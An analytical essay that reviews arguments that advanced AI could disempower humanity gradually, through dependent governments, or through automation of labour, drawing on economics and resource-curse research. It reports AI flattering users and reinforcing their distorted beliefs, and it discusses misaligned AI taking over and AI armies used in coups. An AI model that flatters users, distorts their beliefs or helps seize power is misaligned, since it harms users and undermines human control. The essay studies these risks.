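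This part of the argument has a serious gap. Kulveit and colleagues show that economic, cultural and political influence reinforce one another, but this means that strength in one can support the others, just as weakness in one can undermine them. The forum post's author asked why the three wouldn't keep each other strong, given that they start out strong. One of the paper's authors replied that they could easily weaken each other instead, which is true but doesn't establish which outcome is more likely. Whether Harwick's council restrains the insurer or the insurer captures the council depends on how quickly each acts and how much bargaining power the residents still have when the dispute begins.

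Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who studies the philosophy and governance of AI, proposed a different slow route in 2025, the "Perfect Storm MISTER" scenario. As Jedlička summarises it, moderate harms from AI accumulate and combine until society can no longer absorb a shock. They then set off a chain of events that ends in irreversible collapse. MISTER stands for manipulation by AI assistants, insecurity (digital and biological), surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights.

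Kasirzadeh's scenario requires less capable AI than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. AI can spread false stories, watch people and disrupt a labour market without being able to replace people, and it already does some of this. But the scenario ends in collapse, which is harder to defend, since societies have recovered from very severe shocks and a collapse would presumably also shut down the data centres that AI runs on. Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the opposite ending, in which the economy does extremely well but people are no longer important to it.

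### Rich but marginal, or unable to afford food

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be much richer than today, but they have little influence over society's direction because AI does nearly all the work and makes nearly all the decisions. Restrepo's model, in which wages stay above zero while labour's share of income approaches zero, fits this description. Duvenaud thinks this phase could last a long time and be pleasant for the average person, with cheap services, luxury apartments and little pressure to take more away from people.

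Some people would accept that bargain, and it may not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. The paper adds that depending on AI does not necessarily lead to this. Harwick's residents would have given up a lot of influence, but they could recover it if they still had votes, savings and the ability to run the town themselves.

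Duvenaud described how relative disempowerment could become absolute, leaving people unable to afford the land, energy or food they need. The machine economy keeps doubling until some basic resource, perhaps land or power, runs short. Companies run by AI can earn more from an acre or a kilowatt than a family can, so they outbid the family for it. Suppose a Harwick family spends a tenth of its income on land, energy and food, its income grows by 2% a year, and the price of those essentials rises by 20% a year. After about fourteen years the essentials would cost the family's entire income. These figures are invented, but people could become destitute in this way even if nobody's income fell.

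Families who own land would gain from the same rise in prices. Tenants and people who live on fixed payments would be in danger first, and their survival would depend on whether the government raised the payments. By then, they would have lost most of the influence that had once made governments listen to them. If the payments stopped or fell too far behind prices, people would have fewer children, go hungry or die, and if this happened everywhere, humanity could die out without an attack. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the path from lost jobs to unaffordable necessities. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen after AI was already in wide use, by managing how AI is integrated into society and making sure that people's needs are met.

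The step from poverty to extinction is the weakest in the argument. If keeping everyone alive cost 10% of today's world income, it would cost only 0.1% in an economy a hundred times larger, assuming prices stayed the same. Scarcity would raise the cost, but one government or a few rich people could still pay to keep many people alive. Duvenaud acknowledged that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't collect a small share of the wealth forever.

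So he adds a change in moral attitudes. A future government might see a few dozen people living on an acre of land as criminally wasteful, when the same resources could run millions of virtual beings that it considered more deserving. Extinction by this route would require a shortage of basic resources, the failure of both property rights and welfare payments, and nobody with power who cared enough to make an exception. Each of these is possible, but it is a lot to assume that they would all happen together everywhere.

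According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud puts the probability that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80%. That estimate includes other causes besides gradual disempowerment. He thinks it most likely that people will gradually lose some of their influence, and then either developers will fail to align a more capable AI or a faster takeover will happen. By then people might already have handed weapons and infrastructure over to AIs to save money, which would make a takeover much easier, even for AIs at the average human level.

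### Conflict and resistance

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios leave out most of what people do when a new technology threatens them. He argues that in both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts, feedback only makes things worse, nobody organises effective opposition, and society slides towards disaster while people watch.

Jedlička gives examples of organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules to protect its members. Jedlička notes that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups.

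He also expects countries to respond to AI differently. The European Union has a tradition of market regulation, workers' rights and social security, and China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, while the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Within each country, people who get income or companionship from AI might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and people who had lost work or autonomy might form a movement against it. Humanity would lose influence worldwide and permanently only if all these conflicts ended the same way.

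Jedlička argues that fear of powerful AI could cause a break in politics before the AI exists, because people respond to what they expect. He calls this kind of break a "social singularity". A widely believed prediction of disempowerment might therefore lead people to prevent it.

But his historical examples are less encouraging than they look. He says that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived. Workers have usually done better by striking, which works because the employer needs them. While the insurer in Harwick relies on 3,000 adjusters, they can shut it down in a morning, but if the last 300 walk out fifteen years later, it may keep running with little disruption. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is still small and people have less reason to take risks. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider a later revolt, and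 assume that an AI-assisted security apparatus would contain it.

Jedlička allows that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that failed unrest could strengthen the existing order for decades. He doesn't specify what conditions would let opponents win, but he gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth and to expect the outcome to vary between countries.

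### Whether the argument needs misaligned AI

An AI is aligned, in the usual sense, if it does what its developers or users want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or end with some people holding a great deal of power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do earn wages, competition between copies would push their pay down to the cost of the compute they run on, leaving them nothing to save, and governments could tax any surplus. Most people might become poor relative to the owners, but humanity as a whole would still own everything.

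The post's author found it even harder to see how the people at the top would lose control. A few states and companies lead in AI, and the dozens of people who run them would have truthful AI advisers far cleverer than any human. The author guessed that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A slow process would also give people time to study it and respond, which a takeover might not.

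Jan's reply was partly about what "aligned" means. He thinks people could still lose their influence if it means that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, without resolving conflicts in some terrible way. Alignment would solve the problem only if it meant something like making AI carry out the considered wishes of all humanity, and few engineers use the word that way.

He also doubted that ownership would protect people. Property rights exist because states enforce them, so people living entirely off investments would depend on the state more than people with jobs do. A colleague who replied on his behalf pointed out that someone who loses their savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

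Jan also asked whose wishes a government's AI would follow. If it served the government as an institution, officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, although Jan expected the state and its citizens to fight that.

He compared the owners of an AI economy to the British king, who has almost no say in how the taxes collected in his name are spent. Another commenter objected that the monarchy lost its power neither gradually nor peacefully, since one king was executed, another was deposed, and later ones gave way partly because they knew this. Duvenaud's comparison with the English aristocracy works better. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. As Duvenaud understands it, they ended up slightly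 poorer in absolute terms.

Even so, the aristocrats lost out to other people. Factories had human owners, as AI companies do now. For humanity to lose its wealth, AI systems would have to gain legal rights to property, or owners would have to lose real control of companies they still legally owned. The second already happens to some extent, since small shareholders rarely know what their companies are doing.

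The critics seem right that a loss of power by everyone needs some further cause, such as misaligned AI or very poor coordination among leaders. But most people could lose power without misaligned AI if employers and governments used obedient AI for their own purposes, as they use other machines. Misalignment would also be less dangerous in a world that still needed people. One commenter observed that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens, and suggested that this was because the governments depended on them.

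### Why aligned AIs might not prevent it

AI systems that were honest and wanted to help their users might warn them, but a warning is only useful to someone who can act on it. A manager at the Harwick insurer might ask her AI whether automating claims will hurt the town. It could truthfully answer that it will, and that the company will fail if its rivals automate and it doesn't. She would then automate despite knowing that it would hurt the town.

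She needs an agreement that also binds her rivals. The forum post's author thinks such agreements would be fairly easy to reach among the few states and companies at the top, because they deal with each other repeatedly and AI could help them negotiate. One of the paper's authors answered that bargainers often have no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperating. The post's author, trying to make the best case for the other side, also raises a problem of trust. To verify that another country's AI would keep a promise, inspectors would need to see how its developers had trained it, and no government would want to show a rival that.

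Some people might hear the warning and go ahead anyway. In an example from one of the paper's authors, a leader accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Every leader who took such a deal would put pressure on the others, who would need power in the short term to have any influence later.

Companies also might not sell AI that gives unwelcome warnings. In the post's strongest case for gradual disempowerment, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers who like flattery. Their products are accurate on questions customers can check, but reassuring about the distant future, which nobody can check. The post's author found this more convincing than expected but still thought it unlikely, because honesty on checkable questions might well carry over to other subjects and the companies' staff would want truthful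 advice.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another online response to the paper, treats aligning individual systems as only the first of two problems. The second is finding a stable arrangement in which people keep effective control even though AI is more capable and competitive than they are at nearly everything, and the gap is growing. Such an arrangement would be easier to find if AI stayed at the level of an average person. Experts could still check its advice, and the pressure to stop consulting people would come mainly from cost.

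### Measuring the loss of influence

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in everyday use of AI, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Its authors include Duvenaud and Douglas, who also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study looked for conversations that could give users a false picture of reality, and for users who left moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI. Claude models classified the conversations, which kept them private.

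Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed that conspirators were following them. In some milder cases, users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic partner. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

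About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use. The severity ratings are approximate. Over 95% fell within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, so a person might rate a "severe" case as "moderate".

Even the higher rates are only distantly related to the paper's argument. Someone who lets Claude write their love letters has given up some control over their own life, but keeps the same vote, income and legal rights. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection through work. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If the members of those teams mostly approve what the AI proposes, and the teams still outperform people working alone, a growing share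 of important work would stop reflecting anyone's values. An adjuster in Harwick who signs off 200 AI decisions a day still has a job, but she puts very little of her own judgment into those decisions. The study did not measure how common this is.

The paper did find some support for the worry that companies will sell AI that pleases people instead of warning them. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also made up a growing share of the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025, although this could reflect a change in which users were leaving ratings. In a separate test, a model that developers use to score answers during training sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer, even though it was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

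## The case that governments and owners would stop depending on the population

Critics of the gradual route thought it more likely that a few people would use obedient AI to gain most of the power. Drago and Laine (2025) treat this as the main danger in *The Intelligence Curse*. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from the idea that institutions treat people well largely because they need them. They worry that once AI did the work for less money, governments and owners would have less reason to spend money on people or to fear them. Their argument applies even if the people at the top stay in control.

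AI at the average human level would be enough to end much of governments' and owners' dependence on the population, because a population's bargaining power comes mostly from ordinary jobs, taxes and military service.

### What people offer the powerful

A government that builds schools gets workers who earn more and pay more tax. If it also provides roads, honest courts and some protection against bad luck, more of those workers will start businesses. Drago and Laine think companies follow the same logic. Silicon Valley firms have offered engineers free meals and laundry because a good engineer could leave for a competitor.

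In an automated economy, governments would get most of their money by taxing AI companies and the businesses that use AI. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for schools, because the pupils would never earn enough to tax. Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from company taxes, which was 11.5% in the average OECD country (mostly rich democracies) in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If the share from company taxes rose to such levels, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold. But the share could also rise because AI companies had become very profitable, while most people still had jobs and paid income tax.

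*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a similar argument about armies. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, expects an automated country to make weapons without defence workers and to need ever fewer soldiers to use them, so a small country could outgun a populous one. He thinks governments have been accountable to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Horses had similar roles in farming and cavalry until engines replaced them. Binder writes that "full automation could make every state a petrostate"; petrostates live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens.

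Private owners would also need other people less. An investor who wants to build something today has to find talented people, who are scarce, hard to judge and often more interested in their own plans. AI workers would be easy to copy and would do whatever the investor paid for. Drago and Laine expect this to close off the careers through which someone without money can become powerful, such as founding a company, so wealth would stay with whoever had it when AI replaced human workers. This part of their argument depends on AI being well above the average human level, because investors would not replace a brilliant founder with an average one.

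They also think competition would put generous governments at a disadvantage. A state that taxed its AI companies to support its people would have less to invest and might fall behind a state that didn't. How much this matters depends on the stage of automation. Binder estimates that output could double every year if a country reinvested all of it. If growth fell in proportion to whatever the country spent on other things, a country that spent 1% of its output on its people would be only about 5% behind a rival that spent nothing on them after ten years. The early years would be harder. By Binder's account, people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, so a government in a hurry to build machines would be tempted to cut consumption just as people were losing their jobs.

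### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Anyone who seizes a country illegally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, and officials have to keep collecting taxes and running the ministries. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

A coup requires the cooperation of soldiers and officials. If AI did their work, fewer people would be in a position to refuse. The AI wouldn't need exceptional ability, because most of these people do fairly ordinary jobs. The plotters could act before AI ran the whole economy, but they would need enough reliable machines to control the capital and enough AI clerks to keep the government working.

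Drago and Laine are unsure whether coups would become easier overall. An AI army would help a plotter because fewer people would have to agree before it acted. But its owners could write the chain of command into its software, so that the machines ignored anyone without the right permissions. This would probably work better against a rebellious colonel than against a president who already held the permissions and wanted to cancel an election. Developers could build AI soldiers to refuse clearly unconstitutional orders, as some human soldiers do, but this protection would fail if someone could secretly change the software.

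### What happened in oil states

No country has automated its economy, so the nearest evidence comes from governments that rely on oil revenue. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, and call the harm such wealth can do the resource curse. Drago and Laine use the example of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Congo is a doubtful example, because Ross (2015) reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and found that only petroleum was consistently linked to less democracy and worse institutions.

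In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross published one of the first statistical tests of whether oil makes states less democratic, using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each state's democracy score with its oil exports five years earlier, as a share of its economy, and controlled for income, religion and the state's previous score. By his estimate, oil lowered the score of a state as dependent on it as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. The effect shrank by about 40% when he also controlled for whether a state was in the Middle East or sub-Saharan Africa.

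Such comparisons can still mislead, because oil states differ from other states in ways that statistics may miss. Iran lacked democracy before anyone found oil there, as a post on the Gulf Research Blog points out. To address this problem, Haber and Menaldo assembled records going back to 1800 and studied how each country changed over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold democracy back. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited or shown no effect.

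Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, returned to the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often as countries with it. They also objected to studying the 53 countries on their own, because most of them had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved further in the same period.

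They attribute the change to governments taking control of the oil income. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. During the 1970s, nearly all the oil exporters in the developing world nationalised the industry, and their rulers could then pay for patronage and low taxes without asking anyone. This fits the theory well, since oil became harmful when it gave rulers an income of their own. It also suggests that a government would have to collect a large part of the income from AI, which currently goes to private companies, before it could do without other taxpayers. If the companies kept the money, the worry would be less about rulers and more about owners.

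Countries that have begun to run out of oil allow a test in the other direction. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil production peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with those of other oil producers. Ten years after it, 33 of the 36 were more democratic than they had been, and after fifteen years their scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend. The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. Another cause might explain these changes, but it would have to coincide with 36 separate peaks, which makes the study more persuasive than most comparisons between countries.

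The link between oil and democracy varies widely from place to place. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013), as described in Ross's review, pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative link overall that varied considerably between regions and types of institution. Work by Thad Dunning, cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, shows that Latin American countries with oil have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, found that politics in Guyana, which recently discovered a very large amount of oil, had not changed as the resource curse theory predicts. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, by the same two researchers, reports that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, although there is substantial evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive.

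### Why Norway escaped

Whether oil destroys existing democracies is more relevant to people who live in one, but the evidence that it does is much weaker. Ross found that oil made democracies more stable in some studies, had no effect in others, and in a few appeared to help rich democracies and harm poor ones.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 countries one at a time. They compared each country with a weighted mix of countries that had no large oil discoveries but had followed a similar path until the country's own discoveries peaked. After the peak, democracy was on average 8% lower than in the comparison mix. India and Colombia, which had been highly democratic before the peak, showed no significant change.

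Norway fits this pattern. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, decades before it found oil, with little corruption and a press that watched the government closely, so its voters could insist on sharing the money. Its public wealth fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine accept that good government let Norway avoid the resource curse, but doubt that many countries could copy it.

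Norway is also less of a test than it seems. About 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it still conscripts young people into its army. The government has never been able to ignore its citizens, so its record doesn't show how it would treat them if it could. Even the harshest oil states have needed people to guard the palace, run the ports and staff the ministries, and an automated state would need fewer people than any of them. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them, but Drago and Laine point out that AI wouldn't run out.

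### Armies, taxes and the vote

The claim that governments gave people rights because they needed those people is older than AI. Drago and Laine take one version from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons concentrated power in a small elite of chariot warriors. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, so massed infantry replaced the charioteers and inequality fell. On this view, states adopt whatever social arrangements help them compete, so how well people live depends on which arrangements are most competitive.

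Modern history offers some support. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and two years later it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men for the Vietnam War who were too young to vote. But military need was neither necessary nor sufficient for extending political rights. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 with no intention of sending them to war, and the Soviet Union conscripted tens of millions of people while remaining a dictatorship.

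The end of mass armies is a better test of the argument. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result, and both have since fought wars with professional volunteers. So a right can outlast the need that helped to create it, at least for half a century. But both governments still relied on their citizens for taxes and labour, and could have brought conscription back.

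The evidence on taxes is also mixed. Ross's 2001 study found that states that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods tended to be more democratic a year later. The link faded when he measured democracy two or three years later, which suggests that people react to new taxes quickly or not at all. Taxes also explained only about a sixth of the apparent effect of oil. Taxation therefore seems to play a fairly small part, if any, in keeping governments accountable.

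Rulers have also made concessions because they feared a revolt. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two dictatorships with similar oil income per person. Oman's ruler spent heavily on public services, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and 109 infants per thousand still died in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think rulers provide welfare mainly when they see a threat to their own survival.

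This is encouraging in one respect, because people can threaten a ruler even if they aren't productive. But Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to find rebels early and armed drones to defeat them cheaply. They also think a ruler who bought off his people could return to repression once the danger had passed. If they are right, people in an automated dictatorship would have very little bargaining power.

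### Protections arranged in advance

If people are going to lose bargaining power, they could use it now to secure lasting benefits. Drago and Laine are not hopeful about redistribution, citing a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and epidemics, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. But some proposals would hold up much better than others once their beneficiaries could no longer strike, withhold taxes or refuse to serve.

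Wide ownership of shares would give people an income from AI companies that didn't depend on their labour, but people could sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers exchangeable for shares in state companies. Many who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled the most valuable firms. A rule against selling would help, but shareholders would still depend on the courts to protect what they owned. Small shareholders would be safest if they held the same shares as the rich, because a government that cancelled those would alarm people whose support it still wanted. A special class of shares for ordinary citizens would be much easier to cancel. If ordinary citizens and the rich held the same shares, ownership could probably survive the loss of labour's bargaining power, though not a ruler who had an AI army and didn't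 need investors either.

People can't sell their share of a public wealth fund, because the state holds the assets for everyone. Even Norway's fund would not replace a wage at present, since a 3% return on $300,000 per person is $9,000 a year. A fund that owned a large part of a fast-growing AI industry could pay far more, and it would give voters some control over the companies. But it would also concentrate a nation's wealth under the government's control. Voters could protect the fund without strikes as long as elections decided who ran the government, but anyone who seized the government would get the fund too.

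Basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is easier to introduce than the other measures, but also easier to cut. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil since 1982. In 2016 the governor roughly halved it to help close a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court later upheld his decision. This happened even though Alaskans had jobs, votes and other forms of influence. A payment that a government must renew each year depends on its goodwill or its fear of voters, so a basic income on its own would be the least likely of these measures to last. Drago and Laine also doubt that states would extend such payments to foreigners, and a country with no AI companies would have little to tax to fund its own.

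Constitutional rights are better supported by evidence than the financial schemes, because countries that were already democratic when they gained oil wealth have mostly kept their democracies intact. But enforcing rights requires judges to rule against the government, and officials and police to accept the ruling. If AI replaced the officials and police, the right to vote would depend on who instructed those systems. A constitution designed for this might require human officers to approve any use of force against citizens, divide control of military AI between several institutions, and let outsiders inspect the software. Such rules could still work after strikes and conscription ended, because they would preserve people's ability to refuse in the jobs where refusal matters most. They would have to be in place before the government had AI forces it could use to resist them.

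Drago and Laine don't think laws and institutions would be stable by themselves. They want developers to build AI that makes individuals more productive and to spread it widely, so that people still have something to offer. If this worked, it would address the cause of the problem. But a person with AI would have to keep outperforming AI alone, or at least be worth the extra cost, and that becomes harder as AI improves.

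### People who already live without working

The best reply to this argument is that modern societies already protect large numbers of people who do no paid work. Pensioners can't strike, few of them could fight, and many receive far more from the state than they pay in tax. Governments still spend enormous sums on them, and politicians are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Landlords and shareholders live off property they may have inherited, and courts enforce their claims without asking whether the owners are useful. Governments also pay for the care of people who will never be able to work. If rights depended on usefulness, all these groups should be treated much worse than they are.

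Drago and Laine's theory can explain part of this. Pensioners live among workers who are fond of them and expect to grow old themselves. In 1995, French transport workers stopped much of the country's traffic until the government dropped its plan to cut public-sector pensions. If nobody worked, no group could strike on behalf of the others. Property rights have also been less reliable for people without political power. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States and won a Supreme Court case against the state of Georgia in 1832. Six years later, the army forced them off their land. The settlers wanted the land, did not need Cherokee labour, and had votes the Cherokee didn't have.

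Both examples suggest that political power matters more than usefulness. Pensioners do well because they vote in real elections, and AI would not automatically change that. A democracy with a fully automated economy might keep paying its citizens for generations, particularly as the payments shrank to a tiny share of its output. The danger would come if a government decided to stop holding real elections. Today it would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient soldiers. If AI did the work, most of that resistance would disappear, and people would depend on the courts, divided control of the AI, and the few humans still able to refuse to cooperate.

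## The case that the economy would still need people

All three routes to displacement assume that AI could take over most of what people do for a living. Many economists and some computer scientists doubt that it could, even if it becomes much better than it is now. They expect an automated economy to still have work that only people can do, that customers want a person to do, or that the law requires a person to do.

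Some of their arguments show only that the economy would need some people, perhaps one worker in twenty. Those workers would have plenty of bargaining power, but everyone else might have none. Proving that governments and owners would still depend on the population as they do today requires showing that the economy would need most people.

### When the slowest task sets the pace

Imagine a company that makes and fits kitchens. It employs 100 people, five on each of twenty tasks, and each group of five can do its task for one kitchen a day. The company can't skip any task, so the number of kitchens it finishes, *Y*, is the smallest of the twenty outputs:

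*Y* = min(*Y*<sub>1</sub>, *Y*<sub>2</sub>, …, *Y*<sub>20</sub>)

Machines then take over nineteen of the tasks and do them instantly for almost nothing. The company still finishes one kitchen a day, because the five people on the last task are no faster than before. But five more people on that task would now produce a second kitchen each day, which used to take another hundred people. Each extra worker adds twenty times as much as before, so the company can afford to pay far more to hire one.

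Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links" and apply the idea to the whole economy. They use a gentler formula, in which plenty of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. In its simplest form it is

*Y* = (Σ *Y*<sub>i</sub><sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ − 1)</sup>

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one task can stand in for another. As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes the kitchen company's minimum. Whenever σ is below 1, unlimited amounts of some tasks still leave total output finite. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3. If the tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

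(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 1%. Making all cognitive work infinitely productive, estimated at a third of GDP, would raise it by about 18%. But these results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of the automated work can make up for a shortage of everything else. If σ were 0.75, automating all cognitive work would more than triple GDP, and if it were 1, GDP would become infinite. Nobody has been able to measure σ in an economy where AI does most office work.

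The best evidence for weak links is historical. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones points out that an ordinary desk computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. They got the task percentages by asking ChatGPT what companies had automated, so the exact numbers are shaky.

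A single job can contain bottlenecks too. Economists call a process "O-ring" if one bad step ruins the whole product, after the rubber seal whose failure led to the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's 2015 argument that automating some steps "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain". In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) modelled a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, with the quality of each task multiplied together to give the quality of the whole job.

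Suppose a consultant spends half her week on research and half on advising clients, and the quality of each equals the fraction of the week she spends on it. Her output is the product of the two qualities, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If AI does the research at the same quality of 0.5 and she spends the whole week advising, her output doubles to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the tasks a machine could do, overstate how many people would lose their jobs. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a blog post about their paper, argues that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. But in Gans and Goldfarb's model, workers gain when automation is partial. They also find that a company may have to automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve smoothly, so the consultant might do well for years and then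 lose the whole job at once.

### Five workers or a hundred

The bottleneck at the kitchen company guarantees work for five people. The company needs all 100 only if customers buy twenty kitchens a day. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that a technology's effect on jobs depends on how much more people buy when the product gets cheaper. Few households want twenty kitchens, so the other 95 workers would have work only if customers used the money they saved to buy something else that takes human work.

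Jones and Tonetti's simulations suggest that this could happen across the whole economy. Whatever machines make becomes so cheap that people spend a growing share of their money on everything else. If people must always do a few per cent of tasks, labour eventually receives nearly all income. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, labour still receives a little over 60% of income. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines take over every task. These results are the best theoretical support for the claim that the economy would need most people, since a tiny fraction of tasks could employ the entire workforce. Restrepo found a labour share near zero because he assumed that AI could do all valuable work.

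However, Jones and Tonetti assume in these simulations that everyone has a job and that any worker can do any task equally well. Under that assumption, a bookkeeper who lost their job could rewire a renovated building or help a patient with dementia through a confused night, two of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) instead lets the number of jobs for people shrink. Near full automation, total labour income can collapse because hardly any jobs are left, even if pay in those jobs stays high or keeps rising.

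The few remaining workers could bargain hard, but only while nobody could replace them. When about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government fired more than 11,000 of them and kept many flights going with supervisors and military staff.

Binder uses the kitchen company's arithmetic to argue that bottlenecks would matter less than people think. If people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, so production can grow twenty-fold before it needs more workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a much smaller gain, about 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3, because it leaves the same number of people on the remaining tasks. Moving everyone onto those tasks multiplies the gain by another twenty. At Binder's estimate of roughly one doubling a year, twenty-fold growth would take a little over four years, or about seven if the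 economy reinvested only half its output. He expects that someone will probably have automated the last tasks by then.

The same calculation shows how many people the economy would need as production grew. If each worker's output stayed the same, it would need 5% of the workforce at first, 40% once production had grown eightfold, and everyone once it had grown twentyfold. If machines then took over the last task, the need for people would suddenly disappear after rising for years. Rising demand for workers would therefore be weak evidence that their position was safe.

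A lot depends on how long some tasks will still need people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If machines everywhere improved as fast as computers have, growth would approach 10% by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always needed people. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), considers even the fastest scenario too slow and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, based on an expectation that automation will come earlier. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links.

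In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. One of his examples of work people must still do is choosing which hypothesis to test. AI at the average human level would probably be bad at that, but very few people do it for a living.

### Slow organisations and human supervisors

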